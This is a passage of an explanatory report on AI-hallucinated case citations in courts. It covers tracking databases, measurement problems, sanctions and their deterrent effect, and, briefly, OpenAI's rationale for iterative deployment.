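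Often nobody knows which program produced the error. An earlier copy of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from 9 to 23 January 2026. The column for the AI tool reads "Implied" for 44 of them and "Unidentified" for three, and names a product for the other three. Vaquill AI found that about eight in ten of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer have one of those first two labels. In one of the earliest entries, from May 2023, an Australian appeal court wrote only that a man without a lawyer was "perhaps" helped by a program such as ChatGPT.

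Some entries fit the definition even more loosely. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material, but Charlotin included the case after his own citation-checking program found at least two hallucinations. In Gharavi v. Google, a declaration cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist, and the court accepted that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. In 2026, a reader who cannot find a cited case will probably suspect a chatbot, so some entries may record ordinary human mistakes. These are probably few, because a reader can usually still find the real decision when a citation contains a typing error.

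The database also depends on who sends in cases. Charlotin credits nine of the 50 January entries to a single contributor. Without that person, some of those decisions might have entered the database months later or not at all.

Many entries in the database end with a warning, although news reports sometimes treat the total as a count of punishments. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026), for example, describes the database as a record of cases in which courts imposed sanctions. Most of the people in it are not lawyers. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, or 59%, involved self-represented litigants. The worldwide share was also 59% in April, when eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations are Different for eDiscovery Solutions* (2026) found that 790 of 1,333 cases involved only self-represented parties.

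### Separate counts in Canada and Britain

The website Courtready.ca keeps a separate count for Canada. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the count included 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from January to 24 September 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, nearly twice as many as 2025. By 4 November the total had reached 284 decisions from 65 courts and tribunals, and in 230 of them someone had cited decisions that do not exist.

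Self-represented litigants account for 83% of the Canadian decisions, up from 78% in March. Free access to judgments through CanLII has therefore not been enough to stop people from citing invented cases, though it may make those cases easier to notice. In June 2026 Charlotin's database contained 173 Canadian decisions and 1,116 American ones. Canada had more decisions per person, since its population is about an eighth of that of the United States. It is unclear from these figures whether Canadians file more false citations or their courts catch more of them.

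The British count comes from the barrister Matthew Lee. In February 2025 he knew of two or three cases in the United Kingdom and thought that was a lot. He had counted 38 by the time he wrote *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, an undated article for Barrister Magazine. The count had doubled by 3 September 2026, the date of his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), written eight weeks later, he announced the hundredth entry and said he had expected better technology to solve the problem by then.

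Lee's hundred entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related incidents of false citation. He cautions that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or committed misconduct, and that the total may not equal the number of separate judgments.

By his provisional classification, 24% of the entries come from employment tribunals, 21% from the First-tier Tribunal, 16% from the Upper Tribunal and 17% from the High Court. Tribunals hear disputes over matters such as dismissal, tax and immigration, and many people appear without a lawyer. People representing themselves (litigants in person) account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. The rest are mixed or unclear.

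Lee warns that these shares "do not establish comparative rates of error or misconduct among different groups". To compare the groups, one would need to know how many AI-drafted documents each files. If litigants in person filed four times as many as lawyers, they could account for 64 entries to the lawyers' 18 and still make slightly fewer errors per document.

| Count | Total | What an entry records | Self-represented |
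|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, American entries, October 2026 | 1,492 | A decision finding or implying that a party relied on hallucinated content | 59% |
| Courtready, Canada, November 2026 | 284 | A decision reporting a problematic use of AI | 83% |
| Lee, United Kingdom, October 2026 | 100 | A confirmed, suspected or disputed AI error, or a related false citation | 64% |

In a narrower search, journalists read published British judgments and identified far fewer cases, at least 25 from 2026. topontiki.gr's *Βρετανία* (2026) credits the work to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, while GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026) credits the Guardian and adds that the authorities publish no statistics on such cases. Lee's total covers more than one year and includes cases with weaker evidence, which explains part of the difference. The journalists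 also seem to have counted a different kind of misuse, by a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement intended to secure the longest possible sentence and make a judge cry.

### Why the count can rise while models improve

A false citation has to get through several stages before it appears in a database. The number of recorded cases is therefore a product:

recorded cases = F × a × h × u × n × w

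F is the number of documents people file in court, and a is the share they draft with AI. Of those drafts, h is the share that contains a fabrication. The remaining factors are u, the share of drafts with fabrications that nobody checks before filing; n, the share of filed fabrications that a court or opponent notices; and w, the share of noticed fabrications that end up in a written decision the researcher finds.

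The following invented figures compare two years with the same number of filings and the same checking habits. In the second year, drafting with AI is ten times as common, and an AI draft is a quarter as likely to contain a fabrication.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drafted with AI | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| Draft contains a fabrication | 2,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) |
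| Nobody checks it before filing | 1,000 (50%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| A court or opponent notices | 200 (20%) | 500 (20%) |
| Recorded in a decision | 100 (50%) | 250 (50%) |

Recorded cases rise by a factor of 2.5 (10 ÷ 4), even though each document is now much less likely to contain a fabrication. Harm still increases, because courts and opposing parties face 2,500 documents with fabrications instead of 1,000. The last row alone does not show whether models improved.

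The same rise could also happen with no change in AI use or error rates. If courts and opponents had noticed 50% of the fabrications filed in the earlier year instead of 20%, the database would have recorded 250 cases for the same harm.

No one has measured any of the six factors well across the courts, and several have probably changed at once. Liu and colleagues found that the error rate has not fallen steadily. Longer drafts add to the risk. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, complained that a commercial AI system produces 60 disjointed pages where a lawyer using judgment writes three, according to topontiki.gr.

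Courts and opponents have more reason to look for invented cases than they did in 2023. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August 2026 that self-represented litigants now file better-written documents with more fictitious references, which courts have to check one by one. American lawyers have learned that a judge may order the other side to pay for the time they spend exposing a fake citation. But a busy court may not look for them. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in Laredo, Texas, wrote in July 2025 that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI's citation errors.

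eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth. If people had simply become better at finding such cases, it argues, they should also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. Vaquill AI's later count gives the argument some support. Even after Charlotin's late additions, American entries involving a lawyer number only 4 for 2023 and 14 for 2024, compared with 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

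The argument works better against improved searching by Charlotin than against improved detection by judges. Charlotin can go back and find an old decision he missed. But if a judge in 2024 did not notice an invented case, no decision about it exists, and hardly anyone rereads the briefs in a finished lawsuit. More alert judges would therefore raise the count for 2026 and leave 2024 almost unchanged. Still, the rise from 14 to 361 is steep enough that more people were probably filing false citations, though how many more is uncertain.

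The commercial databases provide a rough check on how many written decisions a researcher finds. UNC Law Library compared three American counts at the beginning of June 2026:

| Count | Federal decisions | State and territorial decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The Lexis and Westlaw figures count the decisions each company has flagged with a warning about unverified citations. The three counts are fairly close for federal courts, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. State courts handle far more lawsuits than federal courts, and many of their trial judges rule without a published opinion, so the true number of incidents in state courts may be well above any of these figures. The librarian who made the comparison found it "somewhat chilling" that the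 counts include only people who got caught and whose court reported it.

Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the 719 cases then in the database were a tiny fraction of the lawsuits Americans file every year, and that they would probably remain so even if the undetected cases were added. It also describes the undetected cases as the most dangerous, since nobody corrects them.

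Checking a random sample of filings would avoid most of these problems. In the later year of the invented example, one filing in 400 contains a fabrication, so a sample of 4,000 should turn up about ten. With so few, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about half to nearly double the measured rate. At 15 citations per filing and two minutes per lookup, the work would take 2,000 hours, but relying on a figure that mixes six unknowns would be much worse.

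Courts could also notice a smaller share of false citations in future. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in November 2026 that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to tell when its answer is wrong. If that happened to judges and opposing lawyers, the databases would record fewer cases even as false citations increased.

### Prosecutors

Very few entries concern officials. Only about 20 of the 1,492 American entries name neither a self-represented litigant nor a lawyer, and those 20 include expert witnesses as well as prosecutors and judges. The exact number of officials is unclear because the much larger lawyer category includes some government lawyers. An invented precedent from an official can do a different kind of damage, because prosecutors ask courts to convict and imprison people, and judges' orders bind the parties.

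One of the January 2026 entries is Kjoller v. California, in which a California appeal court ordered an explanation after a prosecutor's filing cited a fabricated case and misrepresented other authority. Lawyers for the federal government have submitted similar filings. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department lawyer in Michigan who cited an appeals decision that did not exist. Chief Judge Hala Jarbou wrote that generative AI had probably produced the citation. Months earlier, a judge in North Carolina had criticised a former Justice Department lawyer over false quotations and erroneous citations.

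In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) apologised to the High Court in the summer of 2026 after two invented cases appeared in extradition appeals. According to GSMinfo, the judge accepted the apology but said the episode showed the risk of using AI tools without proper control.

A few months later, on 3 November, the Guardian reported another incident, in which a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post, quotes the article at length. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on the precedent "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, lawyers can pick up invented precedents without opening a chatbot, and an office ban on chatbots would not have prevented this error.

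### Judges

The best-documented example of a judge's own error is Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, a challenge to a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named the wrong parties and referred to made-up material. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, he replaced the order and at first declined to explain the errors.

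That October he told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that a law clerk had used the AI service Perplexity as a "drafting assistant". He called the release of the draft "a lapse in human oversight". Another federal judge admitted to Grassley that a staff member had used AI to prepare a faulty order in an unrelated case. Both judges said their chambers had issued the orders without the usual review.

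Wingate later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law, and Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 22 October 2026 three appeal judges cancelled the injunction and gave the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. They also thought an objective observer might doubt that the proceedings were impartial. *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* (Overley, 2026) reports that the judges blamed careless use of AI for orders full of falsehoods.

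The appeal judges objected to Wingate's legal reasoning as well as to the invented material, so his use of AI was not their only reason for removing him. A passage of their opinion, reproduced in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), shows how long a false citation can go unnoticed. Even the corrected order cited a non-existent decision, supposedly from the Fourth Circuit, and Wingate had incorporated that order into his later injunction. The error was discovered only at the appeal hearing, which the court had scheduled for 31 August 2026, at least ten months after the correction. By then the order had been the subject of a senator's inquiry, and the state's lawyers had good reason to search it for mistakes.

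In Oklahoma, a state judge admitted that one of his rulings cited two cases that do not exist. Dechert reports that he told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT for research. If a lawyer's filing cites an invented case, the opponent and the judge can catch it before the court rules. But the losing side has to find one that appears in the ruling itself, and a litigant who cannot afford an appeal may have no way to get the ruling corrected.

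## How courts punish fabricated citations and whether it deters

Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in Mata v. Avianca. By 2026 some American judges were ordering lawyers and their firms to pay $50,000 or more over false citations, and one judge had decided a lawsuit against a client because of them. The number of recorded cases involving false citations kept rising over the same years. Either the penalties deterred few people, or the spread of AI drafting outweighed whatever effect they had.

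### How an American judge imposes a sanction

Federal trial judges mostly use Rule 11 to punish fabricated citations. Under that rule, signing a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In Park v. Kim (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, said that lawyers must at a minimum read the decisions they cite, which also confirms that the decisions exist. The court reasoned that "[a] fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as quoted by the blog internetcases.

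An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the other side a copy of the request. The opponent may take it to the judge only if the signer does not withdraw or correct the challenged filing within 21 days, according to the text of the rule reproduced by Counsel Stack. A judge can also act without a request by issuing a show-cause order, which describes the specific conduct and requires the signer to explain why the court should not punish it.

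As in *Mata*, a judge in the Second Circuit who sanctions a lawyer without a motion from the other side must find subjective bad faith, partly because a show-cause order gives the lawyer no 21-day period to withdraw the filing. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains that a lawyer acts in bad faith if he knowingly makes a false statement or claims knowledge he lacks. Ignoring warnings counts against him, and confusion does not necessarily excuse him. Conscious avoidance, which Castel found in Schwartz's case, is also enough.

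Courts also have an inherent power, independent of any rule or statute, to control their own proceedings. It covers any bad-faith conduct, even when no signed paper is involved. A federal statute, section 1927, lets a judge make a lawyer personally pay the extra costs of dragging out a case. These powers matter because a judge acting unprompted under Rule 11 can order a penalty payable to the court but cannot make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees.

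Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender from repeating the conduct, or others in a similar position from doing the same. A judge who raises the penalty is therefore predicting its effect on behaviour, and few judges have had more than other courts' rulings to base that prediction on.

English judges rely on similar powers but have given more attention to the people who supervise lawyers. In Ayinde v Haringey, a barrister cited invented cases in a claim against a London council. A High Court judge ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*. He also disallowed part of their fees. The case then went to a panel of senior judges. The Divisional Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes the panel's authority as an inherent power to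 enforce lawyers' duties to the court. The panel heard the case alongside another involving fictitious citations and decided against contempt proceedings in both. But it told heads of chambers (barristers' offices) and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" on AI, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports, and judges in future cases will ask whether they have done so.

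### Penalties from a warning to removal

Similar conduct can lead to very different results, even within one state. *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal court opinion, lists several outcomes. In *Takefman v. Pickleball Club* (2025), the court only warned about using generative AI without verifying the results. In *Russell v. Mells* (2025), another Florida appeal court referred a lawyer to the state bar.

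Some judges prefer training to fines. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Fines vary widely. In Mid Central v. HoosierVac (2025), an Indiana magistrate judge recommended a $15,000 fine for three briefs with invented cases, and the district judge reduced it to $6,000. The table gives four other examples. The first comes from The Straits Times, and the second from The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The Oregon figures come from another 2026 post on the same blog, and the Illinois figures from Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

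| Court | Errors | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Louisiana, May 2026 | 7 false or misrepresented quotations | $1,000, plus a three-hour course |
| Federal court, New York, April 2026 | At least 7 fabricated citations | $2,500 |
| Oregon appeal court, 2026 | At least 15 fabricated citations and 9 false quotations | $10,000 |
| Illinois trial court, December 2025 | 14 cases cited for things they do not say | $10,000 for the lawyer and $50,000 for her firm |

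The number of errors does not explain these amounts well. In the Illinois case, another court had already sanctioned the same lawyer over at least 12 invalid citations from ChatGPT. She and several colleagues had also published articles on the dangers of unverified AI. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent case law. The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 cases was false, and said he did not consider reviewing the cases part of his final check.

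In the New York case, Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, the magistrate judge defined fabricated citations narrowly. He counted a case only if nobody could find it by name, or if it was not where the lawyer said it was and had nothing to do with her point. He excluded real cases cited with a wrong page or name, and even real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised. The lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, swore that her usual process included checking each citation by hand. The judge concluded that she could not have done so here, because a check would have exposed the fakes at once.

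Lawyers who are not candid can make their position worse. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh $2,500 for failing to verify an AI-written reply brief and for not being forthcoming when the court asked about it.

An order to pay the opponent's legal fees often costs more than a fine. In Rivera v. Triad Properties, an Alabama case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), Judge Anna Manasco found that the lawyer Joshua Watkins had repeatedly misled the court about his use of AI. She also sanctioned his former firm, which paid for the AI tool and encouraged lawyers to use it but could not explain how it enforced any policy on responsible use. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the fees exceeded $47,000 and that the court publicly reprimanded both the lawyer and the firm.

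Opponents do not always recover their fees. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief full of invented quotations. The court refused to award fees to the other side because, the ABA Journal reports, the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the problem only from the show-cause order.

A court can also strike a filing, which means refusing to consider it. In Hanson v. Nest Home Lending (2025), a Colorado magistrate judge recommended striking several filings by self-represented plaintiffs. According to the blog post *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), he also recommended that they attach a detailed certification to future filings and go to a legal clinic for people without lawyers. The clinic offers help with research they could not do on their own.

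Referral to a disciplinary body puts a lawyer's right to practise at risk. In Park v. Kim, Jae Lee cited one non-existent decision she got from ChatGPT. The Second Circuit referred her to its grievance panel and told her to give her client a copy of the ruling, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings*. The panel could pass the matter to a committee with the power to bar her from practising before that court.

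In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), Manasco removed three lawyers from the defense of a former Alabama prisons commissioner, publicly reprimanded them, and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. The UIC Law Library reports that in another Alabama case, Heimkes, the judge ordered a lawyer to file the sanctions ruling in every case in which he appears for twelve months, so other judges and opponents will know to check his work.

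### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued Affable Avenue and many other sellers in New York for trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods. On 20 June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, read Feldman's brief and emailed him two days later. MacMull had found that the brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. The brief also had two largely duplicate introductions, which made MacMull suspect a chatbot.

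MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief and explain himself to the court. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check a new draft, but MacMull refused. On 24 June Feldman falsely claimed he had already notified the court. MacMull himself reported the errors to Failla on 26 June.

Failla issued a show-cause order. Feldman responded a day late and quoted Ray Bradbury at length. He likened a lawyer's duty to the "sacred trust" of scribes in the "ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal" and admitted that he had failed in that duty. He also contrasted his honesty with the conduct of Mata's lawyers, using a quotation that does not appear in Castel's ruling. Failla traced the quotation to a law firm website's article about the ruling.

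On 18 July she warned Feldman that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. He had promised "database reconciliation procedures", and she replied that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research". Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49". The reporter citation is for an appeal of a criminal conviction. He needed a different Himmelstein case, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

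Failla questioned Feldman under oath on 22 August. He admitted that he had not fully checked the first brief before filing it. He had instead run it through three rounds of review by AI programs, which he thought might have introduced the errors. When she remarked that a quarter of his cases were non-existent, he corrected her, saying, "Fourteen out of 60". He also knew of a bar association library with free access to Westlaw and Lexis, but said he had not had time to go.

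On 5 February 2026 Failla struck Affable's motion and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She first considered the five factors that courts in her circuit use before ending a case as a punishment: intentional bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, a failure to correct it, and the likelihood of more. She gave the most weight to Feldman's persistence. She found that he either knew or was aware of a high probability that his methods would produce false citations, but she did not find that he knew each case was fake.

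MacMull then asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Feldman called MacMull's work unnecessary, but Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to point out an opponent's false citations. On 9 October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59, after cutting the fees by 10%, largely because he practises alone and has limited means. The size of the cut implies that the original request covered about 73 hours of work at MacMull's rate of $575 an hour. Eslinger (2026) reports that Feldman had given MacMull's side the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

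Together, Noland and Flycatcher give lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations, since they may recover the cost if they report false ones but may not if they overlook them. That could raise the number of recorded cases even if people filed no more fabrications than before.

### Whether the client should pay

Feldman wrote the briefs, but the default judgment is against Affable. Failla relied on Link v. Wabash Railroad, a 1962 Supreme Court decision holding that parties are bound by what their lawyers do. A practical reason for this rule is that if clients could escape the consequences of their lawyers' mistakes, those consequences would fall on their opponents, who did not choose the lawyers.

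Still, the client may have known nothing about the problem. In Rivera, Manasco found that Watkins had not told his clients about the false citations or the risk to their case. Rule 11 forbids a judge to fine a represented client for a lawyer's baseless legal argument, which reflects the unfairness of blaming clients for such arguments. A default judgment is not a fine, but it leads to damages that the client has to pay.

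The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could sue Feldman for malpractice. That may be a weak remedy, because a malpractice plaintiff usually has to show that the original case would have gone better with a competent lawyer. The lawyer also needs money or insurance to pay the damages. Failla reduced a bill of about $43,000 because of Feldman's limited means.

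Removing Feldman from the case, as Manasco had done with the lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn, would have stopped him from filing more false citations without deciding the lawsuit. Failla wrote that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions, but her opinion does not explain why removal would not have been enough. Her strongest argument for the default is its effect on other lawyers, since few things would alarm a lawyer more than losing a client's case over an unchecked brief.

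Courts can also decide the merits separately from the lawyer's fault. The Louisiana judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 granted at least part of the motion that contained the false quotations. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite hallucinations still win because they were right on the law. In one Florida appeal, a lawyer named Lopez asked the court to punish him, not his client, and offered to do 100 hours of free legal work. The court referred him to the Florida Bar, according to Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025*.

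### Rules meant to prevent false citations

Some courts try to prevent false citations by asking for an extra statement with each filing. Disclosure rules require signers to say whether they used AI, and certification rules require them to confirm that someone checked the output. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas introduced an early certification requirement in May 2023, as news of the Mata case was spreading.

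Opponents of such rules argue that existing duties are enough. In Park v. Kim, the lawyer Lee told the Second Circuit that it should advise lawyers to be careful with ChatGPT instead of punishing them for a non-existent case. According to Legal Newsline's *ChatGPT's mistakes could cost N.Y. lawyer an $8K punishment*, the court answered that it did not need to tell a licensed lawyer to make sure her filings are accurate. The New York State Bar Association (2024) understood the ruling to mean that lawyers' existing obligations forbid fake cases. The Fifth Circuit considered its own AI rule but dropped it after opponents called it unnecessary, according to a law professor quoted by The Florida Bar (2024).

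Several states, by contrast, have since adopted or proposed new rules. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Demir describes similar steps in Texas and California. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. California requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, and its state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify cited authorities.

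The opponents seem to be legally right, because Rule 11 already covers everything in the Texas proposal. But a statement that the signer has to read when filing may work as a warning, especially for self-represented litigants, who rarely read ethics opinions. It could also make bad faith easier to prove, since someone who has just certified that every case exists can hardly claim he never considered the risk.

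Disclosure rules are harder to defend. They apply to careful users as much as careless ones, and they miss people who do not realise they used AI, such as the Louisiana lawyer who blamed Westlaw Precision. A written duty to verify has limits too. The Illinois firm's policy required lawyers to "meticulously review" AI output, but the partner who used ChatGPT did not do so.

### Evidence on deterrence

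In 2023 Willison hoped that publicity about Mata would "inoculate" lawyers, but in 2025 he admitted that it had not. He suggested that lawyers return to chatbots despite a "mountain of cautionary stories" because finding precedents is one of the most time-consuming parts of their job. The law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* argues that the usual modest fine and embarrassing order "did not slow the spread", and that courts now impose sanctions that "actually sting".

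Some people keep submitting fabricated citations after a penalty. The National Law Review describes a New York lawsuit, LiveVideo, in which one filing still contained an AI tool's offer of a "more coherent version of the text". In September 2025 the judge imposed a $10,000 penalty on the plaintiff and its lawyer, referred the lawyer to a grievance committee and restricted further motions. The plaintiff filed a flurry of motions anyway, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication. Its brief opposing the next round of sanctions also cited hallucinated cases. In June 2026 the judge awarded the defendants $85,056.

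LiveVideo, Flycatcher and the Illinois case show that punishment can fail to deter, but not how often, because a lawyer who paid a fine and has checked every citation since never appears in the records again. LiveVideo is also an imperfect test because the first penalty was for the suit's improper purpose and the lawyer's neglect of his duties, not for the AI drafting as such.

Rising case totals can't show whether penalties deter either, because AI drafting has spread at the same time. Court decisions also come months after the filings they punish. Feldman filed his first brief in June 2025, a month before Johnson v. Dunn, but the judgment against his client counts as a 2026 case. Many cases in the 2026 totals therefore involve filings made before the harshest penalties.

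Canada gives some idea of how the number of cases changes when penalties stay light. Droit-inc reports that 77% of the 250 matters examined by Lexum, the company that develops CanLII, ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. In Courtready's more recent figures, 42% ended in a warning, 35% in no recorded sanction and 23% in a severe sanction. Canada's yearly count is on course to nearly double in 2026, while American entries involving lawyers, who face some of the heaviest penalties, are on course to slightly more than double. This comparison is weak because most of the Canadian cases involve people without lawyers.

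A penalty's deterrent effect also depends on the chance of getting caught. As an illustration, suppose a lawyer charges $575 an hour and can look up the 15 citations in a brief in half an hour, at a cost of about $288. If an unchecked brief has a 17% chance of containing a fabrication, the expected penalty for skipping the lookups is

0.17 × chance that someone notices × size of the penalty

| Penalty | 20% chance that someone notices | 50% chance | Certain |
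|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $85 | $213 | $425 |
| $5,000 | $170 | $425 | $850 |
| $38,878 (the Flycatcher fee order) | $1,322 | $3,305 | $6,609 |

With a 20% chance of detection, a $5,000 fine costs $1,000 on average, which is less than the lookups would cost. Doubling the chance of detection would raise that average as much as doubling the fine, and might be less harsh on the few people caught. The calculation leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation, the hours spent answering the judge and the risk of professional discipline, any of which may matter more than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers weigh the odds, but many told courts they were rushed or thought someone else had checked the citations.

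A better test would compare the share of filings with fabrications before and after a change in the rules, in a state that made the change and in a similar state that did not. Suppose the rate in Florida rose from 25 to 30 per 10,000 filings after the 2026 rule, while the rate in the other state rose from 25 to 40. The estimated effect of the rule would be

(30 − 25) − (40 − 25) = −10 per 10,000 filings

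so the rule would have helped even though Florida's rate went up. The comparison works only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, so researchers would also need to know how quickly AI drafting was spreading in each.

Such a study would take a lot of work because fabrications are rare. If one filing in 400 contains a fabrication, researchers would need about 19,000 filings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half in a single state. At half an hour per filing, checking the citations in both sets would take about 19,000 hours, though software could do a first pass. An easier study could follow lawyers after their first offence and compare those who were fined with those who were only warned. But judges tend to punish worse offenders more heavily, so a higher rate of repeat offences among the fined lawyers would not prove that fines fail.

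### Who bears the cost

All these penalties fall on the people who use the models, or on their firms and clients. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, law firms and parties, so a judge cannot use it against the company whose chatbot invented a case. Anyone who wants a developer to pay has to bring a separate lawsuit.

A related error led to a defamation suit in Georgia, Walters v. OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement in a real lawsuit that did not mention him. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warns users that it can be wrong. A lawyer who sued OpenAI over an invented precedent would face the same warnings and would also have to explain why he cited the case without reading it.

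## What the case shows about the time between a warning and its consequences

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can be wrong, which helped OpenAI win the Georgia lawsuit. Researchers had published the same point years before any court dealt with a precedent invented by a chatbot. Lead time, the interval between the first documentation of a weakness and its first serious consequence, ranges from about six weeks to almost three years for false citations, depending on which event one counts from.

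### Measuring the lead time

| Starting point | To the Mata brief (1 March 2023) | To the sanctions (22 June 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis on GPT-3's false statements, 22 August 2020 | 30 months | 34 months |
| Michael Black on Galactica's invented papers, 17 November 2022 | 104 days | 217 days |
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 91 days | 204 days |
| Natan Slifkin on ChatGPT's invented papers, 14 January 2023 | 46 days | 159 days |

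August 2020 is the right starting point for questions about developers. They had 34 months between a public warning about false statements and the first well-known penalty for relying on such statements. Counting from the 2018 research on translation would make the gap more than four years.

The release of ChatGPT, three months before the Mata brief, is a better starting point for questions about courts and the legal profession, because they could hardly prepare for a product that did not exist. To judge what Schwartz himself could have known about ChatGPT's invented sources, one might count from Slifkin's comment. He then had 46 days to come across a remark on a blog for scholarly publishers.

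The choice of end point matters less. The harm began with the brief, and the court later imposed sanctions for it. If someone had filed an invented case from a chatbot earlier and no court had noticed, every interval in the table would be too long.

Lead time also does not measure how long the harm lasts once it starts. Courts were still dealing with new cases on 22 October 2026, 40 months after the sanctions, which is longer than any interval in the table.

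### The case for learning from weaker systems

Iterative alignment means making AI systems safe by finding and correcting failures in deployed or weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. OpenAI bases its release policy on this idea. The company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. If it arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with great caution. If it arrives through a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the gradual view. It calls the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump saw a setback for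 safety while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that releasing less powerful versions means developers less often have only "one shot to get it right". It also says a gradual transition gives the public and policymakers time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman calls this strategy one of the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard.

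AI safety researchers have given reasons to expect enough time for this. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build, so someone will build it first. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that developers will probably need each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and that a sudden jump would disrupt this process.

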